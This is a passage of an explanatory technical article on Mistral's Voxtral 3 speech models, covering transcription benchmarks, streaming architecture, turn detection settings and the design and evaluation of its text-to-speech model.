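| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | 180 seconds |
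| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | 64 seconds |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | 11 seconds |
| Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview | China Telecom | 2.0% | 224 seconds |
| Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.1% | 74 seconds |
| Zoom Scribe V2.1 Pro | Zoom | 2.1% | 19 seconds |
| Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 2.2% | 42 seconds |
| Mini Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.2% | 43 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | 35 seconds |
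| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | 57 seconds |
| Mini Transcribe 2 | Mistral | 3.6% | 34 seconds |

The last three rows are a selection, since other models also score between 2.2% and 3.6%. As in Mistral's own chart, Small and Microsoft's model are nearly level, and both are ahead of Google's and OpenAI's. Because a different organisation got this result with different recordings, it is good evidence that Voxtral 3 transcribes English well. The drop in Mini's score from 3.6% to 2.2% between generations also confirms that the new model is better. Scribe v2 does relatively better here than on FLEURS, where Mini was ahead of it.

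The ranking supports Mistral's wider claims less well. The launch text calls Small state of the art in English and other languages, but two models were already ahead of it in this test. Mistral's December article still compares Small with Scribe v2, although Scribe v3 was on the leaderboard by then with a lower error rate than Small's. All the recordings are in English, so the ranking doesn't test the claim for other languages.

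Ranks in this table change quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe was fifth in August with 2.6%. Three months later, the same 2.6% ranked thirteenth. Scores can change too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that the Chinese company StepFun took first place in September with 1.7%, but the November table lists the same model at 2.5%. Artificial Analysis had been using the same version of its test since May, so the more likely explanations are a change in StepFun's service or a corrected measurement.

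The same weights can give different results on different hosts. In November, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 4.1% on one hosting company's servers, 4.5% on another's and 10.1% on a third's, possibly because hosts split long recordings differently or use different settings. Given this variation, the 0.1-point difference between Small and Mini, or one word in a thousand, is no reason for an English-speaking customer to choose Small.

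The type of recording matters far more. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) published separate results for three kinds of audio, and Scribe v2 was among the leaders in all of them. Its WER was 1.6% on the voice-agent clips and 1.8% on the parliamentary speeches, but 4.1% on the investor calls. Even with a model near the top of the table, a company transcribing long, technical calls could easily get an error rate twice the headline figure.

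### Names, numbers and context biasing

A transcript with a low WER can still get the most important words wrong. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of values that other software needs exactly, such as email addresses, phone numbers and file paths. Its 300 recordings of people speaking English at work contain 1,482 such values. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper got 87.3% of the values right and Parakeet 78.8%, a difference of about 126 values. For a clinic whose agent looks up referral letters by number, the share of values a model gets right is a more useful measure than Small's 2.1% WER.

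Context biasing is meant for such words. Mistral says it improves recall on technical terms. Recall is the share of spoken uses of a term that the model transcribes correctly. If a dermatologist says "hydrocortisone" ten times and the model transcribes it correctly nine times, recall is 90%.

Recall does not count the mistakes that biasing can cause. Suppose the dermatologist also says "hydrocodone" three times and the model writes "hydrocortisone" each time. Recall for hydrocortisone is still 90%, but three of the twelve mentions in the transcript are wrong, so precision, the share of written mentions that are correct, falls to 75%. A clinic has to measure both to know whether its list is safe, using recordings that include the drugs it left off the list.

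## Live transcription and knowing when a speaker has finished

Realtime 3 transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking, for captions or a voice agent. The developer's program keeps one connection to Mistral's servers open for the whole session, sending audio and receiving text in small pieces. In sample code from Mistral, the program sends 100 milliseconds of sound every 100 milliseconds, as a microphone would, and prints each piece of text as it arrives. A voice agent also needs to know that the caller has finished before it replies. Realtime 3 can detect this itself, which Mistral's earlier live model couldn't.

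### Why short chunks make a model less accurate

A developer could produce live captions by sending short chunks of audio, one after another, to a model designed for recordings. This works at moderate delays, but accuracy falls as the delay gets shorter. *Voxtral Realtime*, the February 2026 paper on Realtime 3's predecessor, attributes the drop to a mismatch between training and live use. In training, the model's encoder could use the sound before and after nearly every moment. At the end of a live chunk, the later sound hasn't happened yet, so the encoder lacks context it was trained to use.

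Suppose the encoder needs half a second of later sound to recognise a syllable reliably. The last half-second of each chunk lacks this, which is less than 2% of a 30-second chunk but half of a one-second chunk. Longer chunks would reduce this share, but the first word of each chunk would then appear many seconds late.

A natively streaming model avoids the mismatch because it is trained under the limits of a live call, learning to transcribe each word from the sound up to that word plus a small, fixed amount of later sound. For the February model, Mistral adapted Delayed Streams Modeling, a 2025 method that treats audio and text as parallel streams, with the text slightly behind. Mistral describes the architecture of Realtime 3 as similar, so the steps below should apply to it too, although the exact figures come from the February model.

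### One decoder step every 80 milliseconds

Mistral trained the February model's one-way encoder from scratch, whereas in 2025 it had adapted Whisper's. The new encoder has 970 million parameters, compared with 640 million in Whisper's, and uses the previous 15 seconds of sound as context. As before, an adapter reduces the encoder's output to one embedding for every 80 milliseconds of sound.

In the models for recordings, the decoder receives all the audio before it writes the first word. The live decoder writes exactly one token for every 80 milliseconds of audio. Its input at each step is the sum of two embeddings, one for the newest audio and one for the last token it wrote. Much of the time no word is ready, so the decoder writes a padding token. When a word is ready, it writes a word-boundary token and then the word.

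The delay setting determines when a word is ready. At 480 milliseconds, or six steps, the decoder can start writing a word that ended at 1.00 seconds from 1.48 seconds onwards. Steps finish at multiples of 80 milliseconds, so the first one after that is at 1.52 seconds. If the word is "eczema" and the vocabulary splits it into "ec" and "zema", the output looks like this:

| Time | Output |
|---|---|
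| 1.04 to 1.44 seconds (six steps) | Padding each time |
| 1.52 seconds | Word boundary |
| 1.60 seconds | "ec" |
| 1.68 seconds | "zema" |
| 1.76 seconds | Padding, if no other word is ready |

During the six steps of padding, the decoder receives six more audio embeddings, so it can use nearly half a second of later sound even though the encoder never looks ahead. The delay is a minimum. In the example, the full word appears 680 milliseconds after the speaker finished it, and computing and network time add to that.

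The model outputs one token per step, so it can produce at most 12.5 tokens per second. Transcribing the Obama speech in Mistral's documentation takes only about three per second, which leaves plenty of room for word boundaries and faster speakers.

When two words become ready at the same step, the decoder writes one word boundary and then both words. Mistral also tried putting a boundary before every word, but the model learned more slowly and made more errors. The decoder started out as the language model Ministral 3B, which learned from ordinary text, and Mistral says grouping the words works better because it keeps the token sequences closer to that text.

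Mistral trains the model on recordings with the time of every word, which it uses to work out the correct token for each step. The encoder starts with random weights, so Mistral kept the decoder's weights fixed for the first 5% of training to protect them from meaningless embeddings. Adding the audio and text embeddings together caused another problem. During training, the numbers in the text embeddings kept growing while those in the audio embeddings shrank, and the model increasingly ignored the audio. A transcription model with this fault could write plausible sentences that nobody said. Mistral fixed the problem with a penalty that stops the decoder's output scores, and with them the text embeddings, from growing without limit.

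The decoder uses only the last 8,192 steps, or about 11 minutes. Memory use therefore stops growing after that point, and a stream can be any length. In a long meeting, however, the model may spell a name differently than it did half an hour earlier.

### How the delay setting reaches the decoder

During training, Mistral drew the delay at random from 30 values between 80 and 2,400 milliseconds, so that one model would learn all of them. The decoder therefore has to be told which delay applies. Half a second after a word ends, for example, it should output the word if the delay is 480 milliseconds, but not yet if the delay is 960. Both the February model and Realtime 3 supply the delay to the decoder through adaptive root mean square normalisation (Ada RMS-Norm).

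The February decoder has 26 blocks, which process the input one after another. Each block takes in a list of 3,072 numbers, x, and turns it into a new list, y, in two stages:

h = x + Attn( RMSNorm(x) )

y = h + FFN( RMSNorm(h) ⊙ (1 + g(τ)) )

RMSNorm scales a list of numbers to a standard size by dividing each by the square root of the average of their squares. Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier steps, and a feed-forward network (FFN) processes the current step on its own. A small network, g, turns the delay, τ, into another list of 3,072 numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number.

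A g(τ) value of 0.2 at some position makes the number there 20% larger when it reaches the feed-forward network, and a value of −0.3 makes it 30% smaller. The delay therefore strengthens some features and weakens others in every block, so the same weights can make the model more likely to wait when the delay is long and to write when it is short. The additional networks have 5 million parameters in total, about 0.1% of the model.

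Mistral compared Ada RMS-Norm with two simpler methods. One adds the delay to the decoder's input. The other puts a special token for the delay in the text stream, and the software has to repeat that token before it drops out of the 11-minute window. These two methods performed about equally well on three languages from FLEURS, a public set of sentences read aloud. Ada RMS-Norm learned faster and had a lower WER.

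### How much accuracy a longer delay buys

vLLM is a project that makes software for running language models. Its guide *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602* gives the February model's WER on FLEURS at five delays, averaged over all 13 languages the model supports.

| Delay | Average | English | French | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 12.60% | 6.46% | 9.75% | 17.67% | 19.17% |
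| 240 ms | 10.80% | 5.91% | 8.00% | 13.84% | 15.17% |
| 480 ms | 8.72% | 4.90% | 6.42% | 10.45% | 9.59% |
| 960 ms | 7.70% | 4.34% | 5.68% | 8.99% | 6.80% |
| 2,400 ms | 6.73% | 4.05% | 5.23% | 8.48% | 5.50% |

Adding delay improves accuracy most when the delay is short. Increasing it from 240 to 480 milliseconds lowers the average error rate by about two percentage points, while increasing it from 960 to 2,400 milliseconds, six times as large an increase, lowers the rate by only one.

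A longer delay also helps some languages more than others. Between the shortest and longest delays, the error rate falls by a little over a third in English and by more than two thirds in Japanese. One possible reason is that Japanese has many words that sound alike but are written with different characters. "Hashi", for instance, can mean a bridge or chopsticks, and the decoder may need the next few words to pick the right characters. A delay that works well for English callers may therefore be too short for Japanese ones.

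Mistral's paper reports that at a delay of 480 milliseconds, the model is on a par with Whisper large-v3, which had access to the whole recording. On FLEURS, the model's error rate is half a percentage point higher than Whisper's 8.23% at that delay, and half a point lower at 960 milliseconds. At 480 milliseconds, its error rate is also slightly higher than the 8.34% of Scribe v2 Realtime, a live model from ElevenLabs.

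Mistral's own model for recordings, Mini Transcribe 2, is a stricter comparison. On long English recordings, the live model has a WER of 6.93% with a 2,400-millisecond delay, slightly better than Mini Transcribe 2's 7.11%. On Common Voice, a multilingual collection of short clips from volunteers, the live model's WER is 10.47% at the longest delay and 15.24% at 480 milliseconds, compared with 8.07% for Mini Transcribe 2. *Voxtral Realtime* presents the model as matching offline transcription quality, but these results support that only for the long English recordings.

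Realtime 3 has the same range of delays as the February model, from 80 to 1,200 milliseconds, plus a single setting of 2,400, according to Mistral. The developer chooses the delay for each session. With the February model, someone running it on their own servers changes the delay by editing a configuration file.

Mistral says Realtime 3's delay is under 500 milliseconds, KIberblick reports. This probably refers to the 480-millisecond setting, the longest below 500 if the delay still changes in steps of 80. In that case, the figure is how long the model waits before it starts writing, and the caller's last word takes a little longer to appear. Readers can't judge Realtime 3's accuracy at that setting from the table above, because the new model supports more than 40 languages and Mistral trained it separately. Before choosing a delay, it would help to run the same recordings at two or three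 settings, in each language needed.

### Why silence timers cut in or answer late

The simplest way to decide that a caller has finished is to wait for silence. A voice activity detector (VAD), which checks each short slice of audio for speech, starts a timer when the speech stops. If the timer runs out before the caller speaks again, the system treats the turn as over. According to *Voice UX*, a guide from Picovoice, which sells speech software, a short timer cuts people off when they pause to think or read out a number, and a long one adds its full length to the wait before every reply.

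In Mistral's scripted phone call, Béatrice gives her reference number as "4402... sorry, 4420 1187". Suppose she pauses for 0.7 seconds after "4402". If the agent ends her turn after half a second of silence, it looks up a letter numbered 4402 before she can correct herself. If it waits for one second of silence, she can finish, but she also has to wait a full second for a reply after a simple "Yes, please".

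No single setting solves this because, according to Deepgram, another speech company, a pause for thought lasts about as long as the silence after a finished turn. Ending a turn early can also damage the data the agent needs. For example, it can split a phone number into several parts, according to AssemblyAI's *turn detection*, a guide to a competing live transcription model. The agent may then mistake the first part for the whole number and use it in a tool call.

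### Predicting the end of a turn from sound and meaning

The words often show whether a speaker has finished. "I'd like an appointment on" is clearly incomplete. But LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, argues in *Solving end-of-turn detection* that text alone isn't enough. In its example, a customer orders a large pizza and pauses. The transcript is the same whether the order is complete or the customer is about to add garlic bread. Pitch may distinguish the two, since a falling pitch often marks the end of a turn and a rising one suggests that more is coming. A detector that relies on text also has to wait for the speech to be transcribed.

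According to Mistral, Realtime 3 uses a separate output head to detect when a speaker has finished. A head is a small network that uses a larger model's internal numbers to make one kind of prediction. Mistral calls this head's predictions semantic VAD, and the software converts them into decisions about whether the turn has ended. Le Recul describes the result as combining acoustic cues with the meaning of the sentence. A transcription model is a convenient place for such a head because it already processes both the sound and the words.

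The padding tokens alone aren't enough to tell when a caller has finished, because the decoder also writes them when the caller is searching for a word or when the delay hasn't passed yet.

If the head gets information about words from the decoder, it receives the sound sooner than the words. At a delay of 480 milliseconds, the decoder hasn't started writing "1187" when Béatrice finishes saying it. For the first half-second of silence, the head would have to rely mainly on her voice and the words before that number. A shorter delay would get the words to the head sooner, but with more transcription errors.

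### The settings and what they can prevent

Mistral built its voice agent SDK on LiveKit's software. Developers can also use LiveKit's software directly, with a plugin that connects it to Realtime 3. LiveKit's *Mistral STT plugin guide* lists five settings for turn detection, all optional:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `start_threshold` | How readily the model detects the start of a turn |
| `eager_end_threshold` | How readily it gives an early sign that the turn may be over |
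| `end_threshold` | How readily it decides that the turn has ended |
| `min_silence_ms` | Minimum silence before a turn can end |
| `end_timeout_ms` | Maximum wait before the turn ends |

The end threshold must be the lowest of the three, and the eager-end threshold can't be higher than the start threshold. Cartesia, another company that sells live transcription, uses thresholds with the same names and nearly the same order, so Mistral's probably work similarly. Cartesia's model keeps estimating, from 0 to 1, how likely the user is to be in the middle of a turn, and compares the estimate with each threshold.

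This example uses invented thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Béatrice's turn starts when the estimate rises above 0.7. During her pause after "4402", it might fall to 0.4, low enough to trigger the early signal but not to end the turn. The agent could start preparing a reply at the early signal and discard that reply when she says "sorry". After "1187", the estimate falls to 0.1 and her turn ends.

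The two time settings limit how much the prediction can decide. LiveKit's example sets the minimum silence to 400 milliseconds and the timeout to 1,500:

| Length of pause | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | The turn always continues |
| 0.7 seconds | The model's prediction decides |
| 2 seconds | The turn ends after 1.5 seconds at the latest |

The timeout in the last row cuts off anyone who needs two seconds to find a letter, which was also the timer's first failure. A longer timeout would help that caller but would also lengthen the silence whenever the model fails to recognise a finished turn. Cartesia describes the same choice for its own timeout, between giving people time to think and guaranteeing a quick reply when the model is unsure.

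O'Shei (2026), in *Voice agent pacing needs more than silence timers*, supports detection inside the speech model but raises an objection. A timer is predictable, while a model that guesses wrong can cut a caller off just before a crucial detail. If a caller complains about being interrupted by an agent with a one-second timer, the developer knows that the caller paused for at least a second and can extend the timer. A predictive model can interrupt one caller and wait for another because their voices differ, even if both pause for the same time after the same words. Deepgram, which sells such a detector, acknowledges that developers have to set its thresholds and then check them.

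A developer can partly address this objection by setting a longer minimum silence, which protects every pause shorter than that minimum, whatever the model predicts. If the minimum and the timeout are set to the same value, the model's predictions have almost no effect and the detector behaves much like a timer. For pauses that fall between the two limits, a developer still can't tell in advance which ones the model will misjudge, so an agent that takes reference numbers should repeat them back before acting on them.

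It would also make sense for an agent to wait longer after asking for an eight-digit number than after a yes-or-no question. This is awkward with Realtime 3 because its settings are fixed once audio starts, whereas Cartesia lets developers change the thresholds during a session. If a developer changes a Realtime 3 setting, the plugin reconnects and discards any text that isn't final yet. The safest time to make a change is while the agent is asking its question, since the caller is usually silent then. The same restriction applies to Realtime 3's context-bias list, which can contain up to 100 words or phrases in LiveKit's plugin. For example, a clinic that finds a caller's file halfway through the call can't add the patient's medicines to the list without reconnecting.

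### Speaker labels turn the detection off

Realtime 3 can label speakers in live audio, which its predecessor couldn't, but it can't also detect the end of turns in the same session. When a developer sets `diarize=True`, the plugin switches off Mistral's turn detection. If the developer explicitly asks for both, the plugin stops with an error.

Leaving the detection off can cause a less obvious fault, in which the agent never answers. LiveKit's software lets a developer rely on the transcription model to end each turn, but LiveKit (2026) warns in the plugin's description that no turn will ever end if speaker labels are also on. The developer can fix this by adding a separate VAD, which detects when speech stops and tells the plugin to flush the audio, meaning to request the final text of what the caller has said so far. LiveKit's software can also use its own turn detector to decide when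 a turn has ended.

Each flush restarts the speaker numbering. If a woman describes her rash and her husband then adds something in a separate turn, both can appear as the first speaker, and the agent can't tell them apart by label. The labels can still separate two people who talk within the same turn. For minutes of a whole meeting, it's better to record the conversation and transcribe it afterwards with Small Transcribe 3 or Mini Transcribe 3.

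### How to compare turn detectors

A fair test has to measure both interruptions and waiting, because a detector could avoid all interruptions by never ending a turn, or keep callers from waiting by ending the turn at every pause. LiveKit says there was no established public test, so it published one called eot-bench, with recordings of real users in 14 languages, including English.

The test treats every pause as a decision. If a caller pauses twice in the middle of a turn and then finishes, the detector should wait the first two times and respond quickly the third time. Ending the turn at either of the first two pauses is a false cutoff. LiveKit runs each detector with many different settings and records the rate of false cutoffs and the average latency, the time the detector takes to respond after a finished turn. It can then compare detectors at the same latency:

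| Detector | False cutoffs at 300 ms | False cutoffs at 600 ms |
|---|---|---|
| LiveKit Turn Detector v1 | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Soniox | – | 5.5% |
| Deepgram Flux | 12.9% | 9.9% |
| ultraVAD | 27.7% | – |

LiveKit makes the detector that ranked first and includes it at no extra charge for agents on its cloud service, so it benefits from the result. It also designed the test and chose the recordings, but it published both, which makes the ranking easier to check. The method is sound because it reflects the choice developers face. However, the lead over Soniox is only one percentage point, and a different set of callers could reverse it.

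LiveKit's own figures don't support its view that the problem is solved for agents that use its software. If the cutoff rate applies to turns, a caller who speaks 20 times would be cut off about once per call at 600 milliseconds and about twice at 300.

These results don't include Realtime 3. LiveKit introduced its detector in version 1.6.1 of its Python software and released the matching version of the Mistral plugin in June 2026, so the comparison is probably about four months older than Realtime 3.

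LiveKit argues more generally against building detectors into transcription models, because a company that changes its transcription supplier also changes how its agent handles pauses, and can only use the detector in languages the supplier covers. The first point is a real disadvantage for anyone who chose a pipeline so that they could replace its parts. The second is weaker against Mistral, because Realtime 3 transcribes more than 40 languages and LiveKit's detector was tested in 14, although Realtime 3's turn detection may not work equally well in every language it transcribes.

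Developers who use LiveKit's software can run both detectors on the same recordings of their own callers rather than accept either company's view. A useful test would use calls with hesitations and long numbers, and compare false cutoffs at a latency the callers would accept.

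## Generated speech, emotion and cloned voices

After a caller finishes speaking and the language model writes a reply, TTS 3 reads the reply aloud. TTS 3 also works without an agent, for example to turn a newspaper's articles into audio. The developer sends text, picks a voice and can add directions for how it should speak. Mistral offers 34 emotion tags, two pace tags and five audio formats.

### Choosing a voice and directing it

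A voice is either a Mistral preset or a clone of a person's voice. LiveKit's *Mistral TTS plugin guide*, which covers using TTS 3 in a LiveKit agent, gives `voice_447` as an example of an American English preset. Voxtral 3 adds multilingual voices with numbered names like this one and still accepts older presets such as `en_paul_neutral`.

The word "neutral" in the older names reflects how Mistral's first text-to-speech model, from March 2026, handled emotion. That model copied the intonation and mood of a sample recording, so a developer who wanted Paul to sound cheerful needed a cheerful recording of Paul. Mistral's *Text to Speech*, a guide to the March model, presents this as a convenience because the developer doesn't need any tags. With tags, though, a developer can keep one voice and change its mood from sentence to sentence.

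Suppose a clinic's agent has to move Béatrice's appointment. In this example, the middle column describes each direction in plain words instead of using Mistral's own tags:

| Text | Direction | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, Dr Martin is away on Tuesday." | Apologetic emotion | A softer voice with less energy |
| "I can offer you Thursday at 5:45 pm." | Slower pace | More time to catch the day and the hour |
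| "Great, see you then!" | Cheerful emotion | A brighter voice with livelier pitch |

A direction doesn't change the words, so it can't correct a wrong day, though a slower pace may help the caller notice the mistake. In LiveKit's Python software, a separate setting from 1 to 5 controls how expressive the speech is overall. A bank reading out a balance would probably want a low value, and an audiobook publisher a higher one.

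Mistral says the new voices also adjust their emotion, pace and emphasis to the conversation. The March model could infer a mood only from the text it was reading, such as "This is the best day of my life!" Using the conversation could help with a sentence like "Your appointment has been cancelled", which is bad news for most callers but a relief for one who has just asked to cancel. But if the conversation reaches TTS 3 only as text, the model can't respond to a worried tone of voice.

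### Names and numbers

Speech has its own version of the spelling problem in transcripts. A model that has rarely met the name Towcester will probably pronounce all the letters instead of saying "toaster". Mistral recommends custom pronunciation for such words, as the counterpart to context biasing in transcription. In LiveKit's plugin, a developer writes out the sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet, a standard set of symbols for speech sounds:

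`phoneme_hints={"Towcester": ["t", "əʊ", "s", "t", "ə"]}`

The hints are case-sensitive, so "Polish" and "polish" can have different pronunciations. But they don't work in the plugin's realtime mode, which sends text to TTS 3 while the language model is still writing. By default, the plugin waits for a complete sentence before sending it. An agent that often begins with a long sentence will therefore start speaking sooner in realtime mode, but without the hints. One workaround is to have the language model write "Toaster" for the spoken reply, as long as nobody uses that text as the written record.

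Mistral's *Speech Generation*, another guide to the March model, advises developers to write numbers as words, because "1234" could be read as "one thousand two hundred thirty four" or "twelve thirty four". A clinic reading back Béatrice's reference number needs it digit by digit, as "four four two zero, one one eight seven". The guide also recommends writing "F-B-I" instead of "FBI", and warns that emojis and formatting marks can make the speech worse. Language models often add these to chat replies, so an agent's written instructions should forbid them.

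Mistral tried to make the March model less sensitive to these differences by using a language model to rewrite some of the training transcripts, so that they included both "5 - 4" and "five minus four". The speech model learns to read either form this way, but not which reading of "1234" a clinic wants.

### How the March model compresses speech

Mistral published the full architecture of the March model in a paper. Its December article on how Voxtral 3 works covers only transcription, so it doesn't show whether TTS 3 keeps this design. The March model and TTS 3 both produce 24-kilohertz audio and can copy a voice from a three-second clip, which suggests some continuity, but the details below describe only the March model.

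The model generates speech as tokens rather than as a sound wave, because a recording at 24 kilohertz consists of 24,000 numbers a second, far too many for a language model to predict one by one. Mistral built a codec with two networks, an encoder that compresses speech into tokens and a decoder that turns the tokens back into sound. The codec reduces each 80-millisecond frame from 1,920 numbers to 37 tokens.

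The encoder describes each frame with 292 numbers. It replaces the first 256 with the closest match from a learned list of 8,192 entries. The match's position in the list is the content token, which mainly captures what the speaker is saying. The other 36 numbers describe how the speech sounds. The encoder squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of 21 evenly spaced levels, which gives 36 sound tokens.

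One choice among 8,192 takes log₂ 8192 = 13 bits, and one choice among 21 takes log₂ 21, or about 4.39 bits. With 12.5 frames a second, the total is:

12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 12.5 × (13 + 158.1) ≈ 2,140 bits per second

That is 2.14 kilobits per second, about 180 times less than the 384 for uncompressed sound at the usual 16 bits per number. The sound tokens, which carry the voice, take up more than nine tenths of the data, so the words need very little by comparison.

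Mistral used Whisper as a teacher to make the content token represent content, which splitting the numbers into two groups doesn't ensure by itself. Whisper transcribes each training recording, and the codec learns to make its content embeddings point in the same direction as Whisper's internal embeddings for the corresponding words. According to Mistral, many earlier codecs learned from models trained without transcripts, and their tokens captured the sounds of speech more than its meaning. Whisper's embeddings also carry more information than a finished transcript, including Whisper's confidence in each word.

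The rest of the codec's training aims at realistic sound. At first, the codec learns mostly by comparing its output with the original recording number by number. The weight of that comparison is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps. Separate networks called discriminators learn to tell real recordings from reconstructed ones, and the codec learns to produce reconstructions they can't distinguish from real recordings. This is useful because two recordings can sound identical to a person even when their numbers differ.

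Mistral's codec still loses some of a speaker's voice in compression, before the speech model has generated anything. Mistral compared it with Mimi, the codec of the speech model Moshi, on a set of expressive recordings. At nearly the same bitrate, Mistral's codec preserved the speaker's voice slightly better, with a similarity score of 0.843 against Mimi's 0.829. Mimi scored 0.902 at about twice the bitrate.

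### Turning noise into a voice in eight steps

The March model takes a voice sample and the text to be spoken, both as tokens. A decoder that started out as the language model Ministral 3B reads them and generates speech one frame at a time. For each frame, it produces a long list of numbers, h, that summarizes what should come next. A small network uses h to choose either the content token or a special token that ends the speech.

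The 36 sound values come from a second network, which uses a method called flow matching. It starts from 36 random numbers and moves them step by step towards values that suit the frame. In training, the network sees mixtures of random noise and the values from a real recording, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real values. When the model speaks, it follows the predicted direction in eight steps:

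x(t + 1/8) = x(t) + v(t) × 1/8

Here x(t) is the list of 36 values at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, and v(t) is the velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which they change. If one value starts at −0.6 and its velocity stays at 1.0, each step adds 0.125 and the value ends at 0.4. The model then rounds every value to the nearest of the 21 levels, passes the finished frame back to the decoder and starts on the next one.

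The velocity combines two predictions, one made with h and one made without it:

v = 1.2 × v(with h) − 0.2 × v(without h)

If the network predicts 1.0 with h and 0.5 without it, the formula gives 1.1, which is a little further in the direction that h moves the prediction. This strengthens the influence of the text and the sample voice. Mistral found that a factor above 1.2 improved most automatic scores, but listeners noticed that the speech then followed the sample's manner of speaking too closely and didn't convey the emotion in the text.

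The usual alternative is to predict the 36 sound tokens one after another, each based on those before it. Mistral tried this and it worked reasonably well, but listeners preferred flow matching, especially for expressive speech. Flow matching is also faster because it updates all 36 values at once. It takes eight steps, each with one prediction that uses h and one that doesn't, so a small network runs 16 times per frame, compared with 36 steps for the alternative. Using more than eight steps brought almost no further gain and slightly raised the WER.

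On one NVIDIA H200 data-centre chip, the March model began to speak after 70 milliseconds with one user and after 552 milliseconds with 32 simultaneous users. A ten-second reply took about one second to generate for a single user. Customers of Mistral's API waited longer for the first sound, about 0.8 seconds in uncompressed PCM audio and about three seconds in MP3, according to the March guide. LiveKit's plugin uses MP3 by default outside realtime mode, so a developer whose agent is slow to speak could try changing the format first.

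### Teaching the model which samples are better

After the main training, Mistral used direct preference optimisation (DPO), as it did with the Voxtral 3 models for recorded audio. To make pairs of better and worse recordings, Mistral had a language model write replies in the style of randomly chosen characters and had the speech model read each one aloud several times. Mistral then ranked the recordings by automatic measures, including WER, similarity to the sample voice, steady loudness and language models' judgements.

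The usual DPO loss works directly for the content tokens, because the decoder gives each of them a probability. Flow matching predicts a velocity and gives no such probability for the sound values. Mistral, adapting earlier research, used the size of the prediction error instead. If the network predicts the velocities for one recording more accurately than for another, it is in effect more inclined to produce the first. The loss is:

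loss = −log σ( −β × (Δ − Δ₀) )

Δ is the squared error on the better recording minus the squared error on the worse one, summed over all frames. Δ₀ is the same quantity for the frozen copy of the model, and σ and β have the same roles as in the usual loss. Suppose both errors start at 10, so Δ and Δ₀ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the error on the better recording to 9 and raises the error on the worse one to 11, Δ becomes −2. With Mistral's β of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.31.

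The errors depend on the random noise and on the moment t at which the network makes its prediction. Mistral draws a separate t for every frame and uses the same draws for the model and its frozen copy, so that random differences between draws don't look like an improvement.

After DPO, the model skipped fewer words and its volume faded less often during long passages. Its WER on a public test fell from 4.08% to 0.83% in German and from 5.01% to 3.22% in French, but rose from 3.39% to 4.99% in Hindi. Similarity to the sample voice hardly changed, although it was one of the two things Mistral set out to improve. Mistral trained on the pairs only once, because longer training on generated speech made the voices more robotic.

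### What native speakers preferred

The best evidence on the March model comes from blind comparisons, in which listeners heard the same text from two models without knowing which was which. For preset voices, Mistral used 77 texts, 66 of them with an emotion that the voice should convey. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged each pair. The table shows how often they preferred the March model, leaving out ties:

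| Opponent | Emotion inferred from the text | Emotion requested |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 58.3% | – |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 37.1% | 35.4% |

The 58.3% at the top of Mistral's paper is a modest lead, and it may leave out ties, since listeners could also call both versions good or both bad. If 40 out of 100 comparisons were ties, for example, a result of 35 to 25 would give the same percentage. ElevenLabs v3, which did better than Flash in Mistral's human tests, was nearly level with Mistral's model when the test asked for a particular emotion. Google's Gemini model won almost two thirds of the time. The test covered only four voices, three English and one French.

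Each model received the requested emotion differently. Gemini got an instruction such as "Speak in an angry tone", ElevenLabs v3 got a tag, and the March model got a recording of the same speaker expressing that emotion. The recording may have helped the March model, because it conveys more than a tag does about how a particular person sounds when angry. TTS 3 has its own tags, and the March result is little evidence of how well it follows them.

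Mistral tested cloned voices separately, using good recordings of two well-known speakers in each of nine languages. Listeners judged how closely the speech resembled the original speaker and how natural and expressive it sounded. Overall, they preferred the March model to Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of cases. The table shows the result for each language, along with an automatic similarity score from a different, public set of recordings. Another network converts each voice into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are, up to a maximum of 1.

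| Language | March model preferred | Similarity, March model | Similarity, Flash v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.8% | 0.762 | 0.541 |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| Portuguese | 74.4% | 0.785 | 0.642 |
| Arabic | 72.9% | 0.746 | 0.539 |
| German | 72.0% | 0.721 | 0.489 |
| English | 60.8% | 0.786 | 0.489 |
| Italian | 57.1% | 0.739 | 0.485 |
| French | 54.4% | 0.587 | 0.378 |
| Dutch | 49.4% | 0.720 | 0.598 |

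The March model has higher similarity scores in every language, which supports the claim that it copies voices more closely. But the size of the similarity gap doesn't predict listeners' choices very well. English has the widest gap but only a moderate lead in listener preference, while Hindi has a narrow gap and the second-largest lead. Each language has two speakers, so one unusual voice could account for some of this mismatch.

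Mistral concludes from the larger lead with cloned voices that its model adapts well to many kinds of speaker. The lead could equally mean that Flash v2.5 is weak at cloning. Listeners didn't compare the March model's clones with those of ElevenLabs v3 or Gemini, so the 68.4% preference rate doesn't show how the model would do against stronger competition.

### AI judges and public votes

Mistral changed the method for TTS 3. According to KIberblick, Mistral says an AI model judged the comparisons of generated speech. This is practical because a blind test in more than 35 languages needs native speakers of each, while an AI judge can rate thousands of recordings in a day and apply the same instructions to all of them.

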